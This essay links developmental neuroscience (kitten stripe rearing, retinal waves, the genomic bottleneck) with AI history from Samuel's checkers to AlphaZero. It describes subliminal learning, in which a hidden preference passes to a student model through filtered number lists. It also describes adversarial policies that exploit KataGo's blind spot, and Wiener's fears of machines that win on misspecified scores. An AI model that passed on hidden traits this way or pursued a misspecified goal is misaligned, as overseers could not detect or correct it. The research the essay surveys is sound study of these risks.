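Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper (1970) tried to change what the cells respond to. They kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, which each kitten spent inside a tall cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. A wide collar stopped the kitten from seeing its own body. Months later, most of the cells they recorded from responded best to lines at angles close to those of the stripes the animal had seen.

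*A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* sets out two explanations. Under *instruction*, which Blakemore and Cooper favoured, a cell that preferred horizontal lines comes to prefer vertical ones. Under *selection*, the cell stops responding well to horizontal lines but is otherwise unchanged. Either would leave a surplus of cells that prefer vertical lines among those that still respond. But under selection, every preference existed before the kitten saw any stripes, and experience only removed some.

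In 1975, Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the striped-cylinder experiment with safeguards against biased sampling of cells and did not find the effect. Stryker and colleagues then used goggles that showed kittens only parallel lines. A preference for the angle of those lines became relatively more common among responsive cells, but many other cells had become unresponsive or indifferent to angle, which looks more like selection. Later imaging of larger areas supports a real effect. *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* shows typical cases from eight kittens that saw only vertical lines for two weeks. Vertical lines took up extra cortex in all of these cases, most of all in the kitten that started at 27 days old.

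Orientation selectivity can develop without exposure to stripes, or to any light. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* reports that cats and ferrets already have it when their eyes open, as do ferrets kept in the dark since before light could reach them through their closed lids. Selectivity for the *direction* in which a line moves, however, is absent when the eyes open and needs visual experience to develop. A property that forms without experience can still need experience to last. *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* reports that kittens deprived of sight in both eyes for three weeks develop normal orientation maps, but that the maps degrade if the deprivation continues.

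An ability can depend on experience without being learned from it. Experience can be *permissive*, allowing a fixed outcome to develop, or *instructive*, shaping the outcome. Water is permissive for a seed because it makes the seed germinate but doesn't determine whether it becomes an oak or a birch. *An early phase of instructive plasticity* describes an experiment that separated the two roles by showing young ferrets stripe patterns with irregular motion for several hours. In ferrets with no visual experience, cortical cells became selective for the irregular motion, but in ferrets whose eyes had been open for one to ten days, the same patterns only brought on the usual selectivity for direction. If acquired behaviour is behaviour that different data would have changed, the older ferrets' direction selectivity counts as built in, even though it could not have developed in the dark.

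### Vision in the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's group redirected signals from the eye to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. They destroyed a region where many fibres from the retina normally end and cut the pathway that carries sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how fibres from the retina then grew into this part of the thalamus, which sends signals on to the auditory cortex.

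Cells in the rewired auditory cortex became selective for the angle of lines and formed a map of angles, though the map was less orderly than the one in the visual cortex. The animals could also see with the rewired cortex. The group trained them to go to one place for a light and another for a sound, and when a light reached only the rewired side, they went to the place for a light. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

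Much of what a patch of cortex does therefore depends on its input. *Against cortical reorganisation* takes a more sceptical view of this case as well, and a sceptic can fairly point out that auditory and visual cortex have a similar layered structure, so the ferret's auditory cortex may have been able to process lines all along. In software terms, the surgeons changed the input x, but we can't tell from the experiment how much they changed the function f.

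### Retinal waves

An animal's retina is active before the animal can see. Bursts of activity each start in one spot and spread across the retina, so neighbouring cells fire at about the same time. These *retinal waves* help to organise the connections further along the visual pathway.

Suppose a cell in the thalamus has three weak inputs, two from neighbours in the left retina and one from the right retina. It fires only if at least two inputs are active together. An input grows stronger if it was active when the cell fired, and weaker if it was active when the cell stayed silent. A wave of activity in the left eye sets off two inputs at once, so the cell fires and both get stronger. A wave in the right eye sets off only one, so the cell stays silent and that input weakens. After enough waves, the cell responds only to the left eye. The genes had to provide the waves and the rule for changing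 connections, but they did not have to assign the cell to an eye.

Anna Penn and colleagues tested the idea in ferrets in 1998 by blocking the waves with a drug. When they blocked the waves in both eyes, fibres from the two eyes did not separate into different layers of the thalamus. When they blocked the waves in one eye, fibres from the other eye took over part of the blocked eye's territory, much as the open eye did in Wiesel and Hubel's kittens.

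The resulting connections are acquired, since different activity would have produced different ones. But the animal's own retina generates this activity, which is similar in nearly every normal member of the species. Here a built-in process works through something very like learning. Retinal waves also complicate the result for dark-reared ferrets, because they continue in the dark.

In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) asked how much structure such waves could produce on their own. They trained vision transformers, networks with little built-in knowledge of how images are laid out, on up to 160,000 frames from a retinal-wave simulator configured for chicks. The learning rule trained the networks to represent frames within the same 300 milliseconds similarly and frames further apart differently. The networks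 developed three features found in newborn visual systems. Early layers became sensitive to edges, later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and units in later layers drew on larger areas of the image. None of these features developed when the researchers shuffled the frames.

The experiment shows that waves plus a general learning rule are enough to organise a visual system in one kind of machine. The paper's conclusion that there is no need to give genes a central role goes too far, because in an animal, genes help to build both the retina that makes the waves and the tissue that learns from them. In the simulation, people supplied the equivalents, including the 300-millisecond window.

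### Newborn chicks and networks with the same view

Justin Wood's laboratory has also compared networks with animals after birth. Chicks are convenient because they can walk on their first day and do not need a parent. They also imprint, which means they try to stay close to an object they see early in life.

Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each alone in a box with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed that object beside an unfamiliar one, from the original range of views and from 11 new ones. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object than the unfamiliar one. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79 per cent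 on the familiar view and 69 per cent on new ones, where chance is 50 per cent.

The laboratory then rebuilt the box in a video-game engine, recorded images from a virtual camera moving around inside it, and trained networks on the unlabelled images. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, used 10,000 images from each of four rearing conditions. Five learning methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent on new views.

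These scores are not quite comparable with the chicks'. To test a network, the researchers froze it and trained a small classifier on its output, using labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of views. The chicks had no such training. When the labelled pictures came from only one range, the networks did worse but stayed well above chance.

The amount of data is also hard to compare. Lee and colleagues ran their networks through the 10,000 images 500 times, which makes 5 million presentations. If a chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it sees about 3 million in a week. The experiments show that one object in a bare box provides enough data for recognising that object from new angles, but they don't show whether networks and chicks need equal amounts of experience.

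### A genome is too small to list a brain's connections

Wood's group emphasises how much an animal can learn from little data, while the neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from how much animals can do without learning, as when a spider spins its web. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring encoded in the genome, and that this wiring also lets young animals learn so quickly.

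The human genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. It has roughly 3 billion positions, each with one of four letters (2 bits), so it holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits. *Lost in translation* compares this with a common estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain, which allows only one bit for each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would be too small by a factor of about 17,000.

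Zador infers that the genome must hold a compressed description of the wiring, in the form of rules for growing it, and he calls the limit on the description's size the *genomic bottleneck*. *Lost in translation* takes the same gap as proof that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be uniform across people. A brain needs 10¹⁴ bits of description only if its wiring follows no pattern. A rule as short as "connect every cell to its four nearest neighbours" can specify billions of connections. The genome is too small to list every connection separately, but that does not show which view is right, because it leaves open how much of the wiring comes from rules and how much from experience or chance.

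Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compressed rules could be enough for an artificial network. They used a small network to generate the weights of a large one. The small network takes the labels of two units in the large network and outputs the weight between them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) traces the idea to the molecules on nerve cells that guide which cells connect.

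A layer that joins 1,000 units to another 1,000 has a million weights. Ten bits are enough to label each unit in a group of 1,000, so the small network needs 20 inputs to take the labels of the two units that a weight joins. With 30 units in the middle and one output, it has 20 × 30 + 30 = 630 weights, about 1,600 times fewer than the layer it describes. It can reproduce only sets of weights that vary with the labels in a fairly regular way.

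Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude. Before any training of their own, some of the regenerated networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for networks with internal loops, which matched directly trained ones on two tasks. These results support Zador's claim that a short description can encode an ability. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because the researchers used gradient descent to find the short descriptions, whereas evolution has only variation and selection.

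A regenerated network's ability counts as built in because that network has processed no data, but the small network that produced it learned its weights from data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* similarly describes the genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience. An ability can therefore be built into an individual even though its lineage acquired it through experience.

### Why a trait does not divide into two shares

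In 1953, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman criticised a common way of judging how much of a trait is inborn. Konrad Lorenz and others raised animals in isolation and treated any behaviour that still developed as innate. Lehrman objected that an animal isolated from one influence is still exposed to all the others. Ferrets reared in the dark, for example, still have retinal waves. At best, such an experiment shows that the behaviour can develop without the missing influence.

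The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a more general argument in 1974, about statistics that divide the variation in a trait between genes and environment. Suppose that we raise two genetic types in two environments and measure some score:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Type B | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Moving any individual to the other environment changes its score by 10, and so does swapping its type, even though the average score is the same for both types and for both environments. All of the variation comes from the *interaction*, the way the effect of each factor depends on the other.

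The apparent share of the genes also depends on how the population is divided between the environments, even if each type's response to each environment stays the same. If the types are equally common and 90 per cent of each live in environment 1, type A averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and type B averages 19. The variance of all the scores is 25, and the variance between the two averages is 16, so type "explains" 64 per cent of the variance. With an even split it explained none, and if everybody lives in environment 1, it explains 100 per cent.

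Lewontin compared the problem to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot sensibly say how much of the wall each man built.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that "innate" conflates at least three ideas: that a trait develops regardless of environment, that it is typical of the species, and that natural selection shaped it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, but using the same word for all three makes it easy to assume that it is.

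Nativists, who think much of the mind is inborn, can reasonably reply that they need not claim a percentage. Some traits develop in nearly all normal environments, and biologists call these traits *canalised*. If a type scored 20 in both environments in the table, that would be useful to know, and "innate" is a convenient word for it. Orientation selectivity comes close, since it appears with or without light.

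People can test this claim if they state the range of environments. Even if it holds, it doesn't show that experience plays no part. Nearly all normal cats develop cortical cells that respond to both eyes, because nearly all of them grow up with both eyes open. Wiesel and Hubel had to sew an eye shut to find out that the trait depends on what the eyes receive.

### The same test on networks

For a network, the usual translation is that architecture and starting weights are nature and training data are nurture. Gary Marcus has used it to list what was innate in the game-playing program AlphaZero. Wood's group supplies figures for a table like Lewontin's. Their image networks were *convolutional*, meaning that each layer applies the same small filters all over the picture, so some knowledge of how images work is built in. Adding layers adds more of it. Pandey and colleagues tested such networks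 on the chicks' task before and after training, and their best learning method gave these scores:

| | 10 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Trained | 88.9% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network scores 16 points higher than the 10-layer one before training but 8.6 points lower after it. Training adds 28.8 points to the 10-layer network and 4.2 to the 34-layer one. If we count only the score above chance, the 10-layer network reaches about a quarter of its final score without training, and the 34-layer network reaches 86 per cent. So there is no single answer to how much of object recognition is built in, even here, where the researchers controlled both factors. The untrained scores also somewhat overstate how much is built in, since they too relied on a classifier trained with labels.

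Starting weights can matter as much as architecture. One surprising piece of evidence is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numerical, then trained a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the model the teacher was made from. After training, it named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12. When the teacher and student came from different starting models, the student mostly did not acquire the preference.

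A model with two weights, p and q, shows how this could happen. Let its output on the number task be p + q, and its preference for owls be p. Both weights start at 1. Owl training raises the teacher's p to 2, which also raises its output on the number task from 2 to 3. A student that also starts with both weights at 1 and learns to output 3 will raise them equally, to 1.5. Its preference for owls therefore rises from 1 to 1.5, even though it was trained only on the number task.

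A second student starts at p = 1 and q = 3. It outputs 4, so the same lesson lowers both weights by 0.5, and its liking for owls falls to 0.5. The two students have the same architecture and training data, but training moves them in opposite directions.

Several experiments with real models agree that a shared start matters:

- *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a teacher that had learned to count letters and then wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved by 16.8 percentage points after training on them, and by 32.5 in a variant of the set-up. A student from a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.8 before training.
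- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction.
- Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy for teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another, which suggests that it travels through accidental features of the shared weights.

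In all of these, the starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so its "nature" was largely earlier nurture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the original random weights from the order of the text that followed. They counted a student as a success if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. Their results for Pythia, a family of small models, were:

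| Teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights therefore makes transfer much stronger in Pythia, but transfer can occur without it. In small OLMo models, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. The strongest Pythia results between different models may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because they came from long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

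The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen a preference for wolves. It named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the instructions at the top of the prompt matched those from training and 12.9 per cent when the instructions were left out, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. They found the effect only when they trained a small set of added weights (the LoRA method), not the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained the whole of a small Pythia model, so that limit is not general.

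Someone reading the number lists would find no mention of owls. What is learned from the lists depends on which model is trained on them, which is another example of the interaction Lewontin described. Inspecting training data is therefore not enough to predict what a system will acquire from it.

### Where the comparison fails

Wiesel and Hubel had to compare a kitten whose eye they had closed with other kittens, which had different genes and histories, or compare its two eyes. They could not raise the same kitten again with normal sight. A developer can copy a network's starting weights exactly, train one copy on vertical stripes and the other on horizontal ones, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. Developers can therefore fill in every cell of Lewontin's table. This still won't give them a percentage for nature, but it will show how nature and nurture interact.

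A network can also be copied after training. A cat does not pass on its cortical connections to its kittens, but a checkpoint contains everything the network has learned, and anyone who has the file can use it as the starting point for another system. Behaviour that the network learned under one developer is then built in from the next developer's point of view.

People can also check a model's starting weights. The Pythia experiments used a public set of models, some of which were supposed to differ only in their random starting weights. Tang and colleagues discovered that these models had not used different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights. They trained two new models with different starting weights, along with a fresh copy of the original for comparison, and ran those tests on these three models instead.

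## Game-playing programs from Samuel to AlphaZero: how much had to be written in

Developers can copy and retrain a network, so they can remove its built-in parts one at a time and see whether learning replaces them. Writers of game-playing programs have done something close to this since the 1950s. Games suit this because their rules are short and exact, and match results show how much a program has learned.

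### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on a checkers program in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

The program looks at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 when captures are pending. It gives each position it reaches a score:

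score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as mobility, and each w is a weight. The program then works backwards to its next move, assuming it will always choose the highest available score and its opponent the lowest.

Samuel programmed the rules of checkers, the look-ahead search and a list of 38 features. He also fixed how piece advantage was scored, counting a king as one and a half ordinary men. The program chose which 16 of the features to use, whether each counted for or against a player, and how heavily.

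Samuel's checkers program learned mainly by playing against a copy of itself. After each move, it compared its earlier score for the previous position with the look-ahead score for the current one. If the score had risen, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the features that had pushed it up needed more weight. The program kept a running correlation between each feature's sign and the sign of the change, and set the weights from the ratios between these correlations. If one feature had a correlation of 0.7 and another had 0.2, the program rounded the ratio of 3.5 down to 3 and gave the first feature 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second.

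Using scores to correct other scores is somewhat circular. A formula that only counted the squares on the board would always be consistent, but useless. The fixed piece-advantage term prevented this. Samuel noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

In the first 28 games, the learning was erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at one time or another, and two of them lost that position and later regained it with their signs reversed. Samuel then made the program change its weights and features more slowly. In the next 28 games, the learning copy won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. But Samuel had used the results of the first series to pick the starting features for the second, so he carried over some of what the program had learned.

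He also tested *rote learning*, in which the program stored positions and their scores and looked them up later. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. The weight-learning program played weak openings and a good middle game. In the terms used earlier for payroll records and spam filters, the rote-learning program mostly accumulated facts, while the weight-learning program changed its procedure. The changed procedure was useful in positions that were new to the program, which were far too numerous to store.

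The list of features was the part Samuel had to write himself. He could not define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, and he had found some of the other features more or less by accident. He wanted the program to generate its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported a much stronger program that used tables in place of the simple weighted sum, though it still could not outplay masters.

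### The argument in *Science*

The checkers program could beat its author, which seemed to contradict the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought this belief was wrong and dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations. He accepted that the program had a rigid list of factors to consider, but he saw originality in its tactics and even in the weights it gave those factors.

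Wiener's main concern was that people might not understand what a machine did until long after it had finished, even if they could eventually understand all of it. Someone who could switch a machine off would still need to know when to do it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine in control of nuclear weapons. It could not practise on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring rules were wrong, it might win on points while the nation was destroyed.

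Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his claim that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

Ada Lovelace had made a similar claim in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but had not built. In a note reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

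Turing (1950) had answered her a decade before the exchange in *Science*. He agreed that her evidence gave her no reason to expect a machine to learn, but the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did learn. He also rejected the related claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him. He thought people denied this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict its output for a new number.

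Turing's answer suggests that Samuel and Wiener were using different senses of "put in". The checkers weights followed from the rules, the list of features, the update procedure and the games. If "put in" covers everything that follows from what a programmer supplies, Samuel was right. But this claim, like Ashby's argument that no machine organises itself, is true of every machine that follows fixed rules, so we can't use it to work out which ones will behave as their makers expect. In his own paper, Samuel described the correct signs and weights as unknown, and he had to run the program to find them. That is enough to support Wiener's worry that people might not foresee what a machine would do.

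Samuel has the better argument on responsibility. The bottle factory goes wrong because its owner chose a bad goal, and if the program had played give-away checkers, whoever set the sign would have been at fault. Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later writings showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He preferred the earlier paper, which blamed the dangers of machines on human stupidity and shortcomings.

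### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Turing also proposed writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, rather than writing everything in. He estimated that a program that could pass for an adult in conversation might take about sixty programmers fifty years to write. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, though, because a pupil taught only with them would learn at most one yes-or-no answer from each.

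The closest equivalent to his notebook in games came from Google DeepMind, whose programs first mastered Go. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A piece advantage in checkers roughly shows who is winning, but no simple count of stones does so in Go, and programmers had never managed to write a good formula for scoring positions.

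David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo in *Nature* in 2016. One of its networks first learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and was right 57 per cent of the time. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win. Both networks received hand-written features as well as the positions of the stones, such as the number of empty points next to a group.

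AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games and no such features. Its network started with random weights. Its input was only the stones in the last eight board positions and whose turn it was, and its output was a probability for each move and an estimate of the result.

The program chose its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation went down a tree of possible moves until it reached a new position, which the network then evaluated. At each branch the simulation took the move with the highest value of

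Q + cP√N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average result from earlier simulations of that move, and P is the probability the network gives it. Of the N simulations that have passed through this position, n tried that move, and c is a constant. If N is 100 and c is 1, a move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and n = 80 scores about 0.57. A move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.2 and n = 10 scores about 0.63, so it gets the next simulation even though its average result is slightly lower. The program therefore keeps returning to moves it has tried less often.

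The search also provided training targets for the network. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2, but 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations went to that move, the update rule pushed the probability towards 0.625. It also pushed the network's estimate of the result towards the actual result of the game. This is a more powerful form of Samuel's method, which also used looking ahead to correct judgements made without it. It also avoids Turing's limit. The results of the 4.9 million games in the first training run contained only about 0.6 megabytes of information, but the search added a target for every move, worked out from the rules.

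AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, with one less piece of built-in knowledge. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, and the earlier programs had used this to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not, because the symmetry doesn't hold in chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

MuZero (2020) learned a substitute for most of the rules. One part of its network turned the current position into a list of numbers. Another part took such a list and a move, and predicted the next list. The search ran on these lists, so it didn't need the rules to work out the result of a move. The program still received the legal moves in the actual position, and the game software still applied the rules and reported the winner.

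| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Supplied | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Rules for looking ahead | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Learned, apart from the legal moves in the actual position |
| Search method | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Network structure | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Board symmetries | Supplied | Supplied | Not used | Not used |
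| Move choice and evaluation | Learned, with hand-written features | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Training scale | About four weeks on 50 graphics processors for the 2015 version | 4.9 million games in 3 days; a larger version, 29 million in 40 days | Chess: 44 million games in 9 hours. Go: 140 million in 13 days | A million training steps per board game, with about 1,000 of Google's AI chips generating play |
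| Results | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1 | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0; the larger version beat a later AlphaGo 89–11 | Against the chess program Stockfish: 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws. Won 61% of Go games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly better at Go; also learned 57 Atari video games |

### Marcus and Sutton on what was left

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that much of it was innate. People had designed the tree search rather than having the system learn it from data. They had also chosen a convolutional network, which suits a board because the same local pattern can appear anywhere on it. Marcus thought general intelligence would need more innate structure, including ways of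 representing objects, places and causes.

DeepMind's tests show that AlphaGo Zero's network had learned a great deal about Go, but that the full program's strength also depended heavily on search, a method that people had written. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. When the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability, without searching, the rating fell to 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. The network's rating without search was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, a professional, with the help of search. In another comparison, two changes that people made to the network's structure were worth roughly 600 points each.

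Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods using much more computing power later overtake those systems. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

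Sutton could accept nearly everything on Marcus's list of what AlphaZero started with, since he favours search and acknowledges that modern networks build in convolution. The two disagree about what else a system needs. The DeepMind programs support Sutton on knowledge of Go, because each version that used less human knowledge played at least as well as the one before. The programs are weaker evidence about other fields. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess because the rules are all a program needs to simulate the game exactly, whereas nobody has such rules for running a factory or for Wiener's example of nuclear war.

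Later chess programs are hard to classify as either learned or built-in. Stockfish's developers added a small learned network in 2020 and removed the last of its hand-written scoring formula in 2024, but they kept a search with many hand-written rules about which moves to skip. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that reached a grandmaster-level rating against people in fast online games without any search. It had learned from about 15 billion examples that Stockfish had scored, so its training depended on Stockfish's search.

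### Chollet's discount for priors and experience

If people can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge or by supplying more practice, skill alone says little about how well the program learns. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this the basis of a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. With the averaging over tasks left out, his measure is roughly

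intelligence = skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

The difficulty term rises as the test differs more from what the system has practised. Priors are what the system started with that was relevant to the solution, and experience is the relevant new information it received. Suppose two programs reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, both with priors of 0.1. If the first needed experience of 0.4 and the second needed 1.9, their priors and experience add up to 0.5 and 2, so the first counts as four times as intelligent.

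AlphaGo Zero's designers reduced the priors but greatly increased the experience, so the lack of human games to learn from does not by itself make it do especially well on this measure. Somebody who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the program's 4.9 million games, and people become professionals with far less practice.

Chollet's formula is hard to apply exactly because it measures priors and experience by the length of the shortest program that would solve the task, and no general procedure can calculate that length. The discount for priors is useful for judging how a system would cope with a task that nobody prepared it for, but someone who wants the best possible chess analysis has no reason to mark Stockfish down for its priors.

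### A learning rule found by machine

People wrote the update rule U in all the programs above. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind replaced a large part of it in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025).

Their system has two levels. At the lower level, many agents play games. Each agent's network chooses actions and produces several sets of predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. At the upper level, a second network takes in a stretch of an agent's play, including the rewards and predictions, and outputs targets. The agent then changes its weights to bring its actions and predictions closer to these targets. The second network therefore computes most of U.

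The researchers trained the second network's own weights by gradient descent, adjusting them slightly in directions that would have led the agents to learn to score higher. Over many agents and games, the network came to use the predictions in ways that nobody had defined. Some predictions came to change sharply just before important events, such as a reward.

The researchers found one version of the rule by training on 57 Atari games. Agents using it scored higher on those games than agents using MuZero's rule or other leading ones. The search was designed partly to raise those scores, so the tests on unfamiliar games are more informative. With the rule fixed, new agents also did better than those using existing rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to find it. A second version, found using 103 games and other environments, did better still on several tests.

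People still specified the games, the rewards, the kinds of output each agent produced, and the measure of distance between outputs and targets. They also wrote the gradient descent that trained the second network. The discovered rule is built into a new agent, although it came from the experience of earlier agents. In this way it resembles the abilities that Zador thinks pass through the genomic bottleneck.

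### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

By the late 2010s, Go programs were far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether such a program would play well in any position. They used KataGo, a free program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program, the *adversary*, purely to beat it.

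The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surround KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program online, without computer help during play.

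Valiant's guarantee covered only new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, which helps to explain how a program as strong as KataGo can have such a large gap in its play. KataGo had learned from positions that arise when it plays itself, and large rings of stones are rare among them. An adversary looks for positions missing from that collection instead of drawing from it at random. KataGo's millions of training games were therefore good evidence that it would beat ordinary opponents, but much weaker evidence about an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

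Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For each, they trained a new adversary against the defended program:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions with the ring trick to its training | 91% |
| Researchers alternate between training attackers and training KataGo against them | 81% |
| Researchers replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

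Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variants of the ring. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. If Samuel had found such a fault, he could have changed one line of his scoring formula, but KataGo has no single line that makes it misjudge rings. Its developers can add examples and retrain it, but then they have to look for new failures.

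### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

KataGo's failures came to light through its play. Thomas McGrath and colleagues instead looked inside a network, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They took concepts that people had already written down as formulas, many of them from an older version of Stockfish, and tested whether they could read them off the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. Their tool was a *linear probe*. If z₁ to zₖ are the numbers in one layer, a probe looks for fixed weights such that

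concept ≈ a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₖzₖ + b

The researchers fitted the probe's weights on some positions and tested them on others. If the probe still gives roughly the right value for, say, king safety, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" showed that many human concepts could be recovered from the network, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Much of the knowledge appeared during a short stretch in the first tenth of training. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games from successive checkpoints and judged that AlphaZero had first learned what the pieces were worth and later improved at king safety. The network had thus learned many features like the ones Samuel had to list by hand.

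Successful probes don't prove that the network uses a concept to choose its moves, because information can be present in a layer without affecting the output. Probes also can't find concepts that nobody has a formula for yet.

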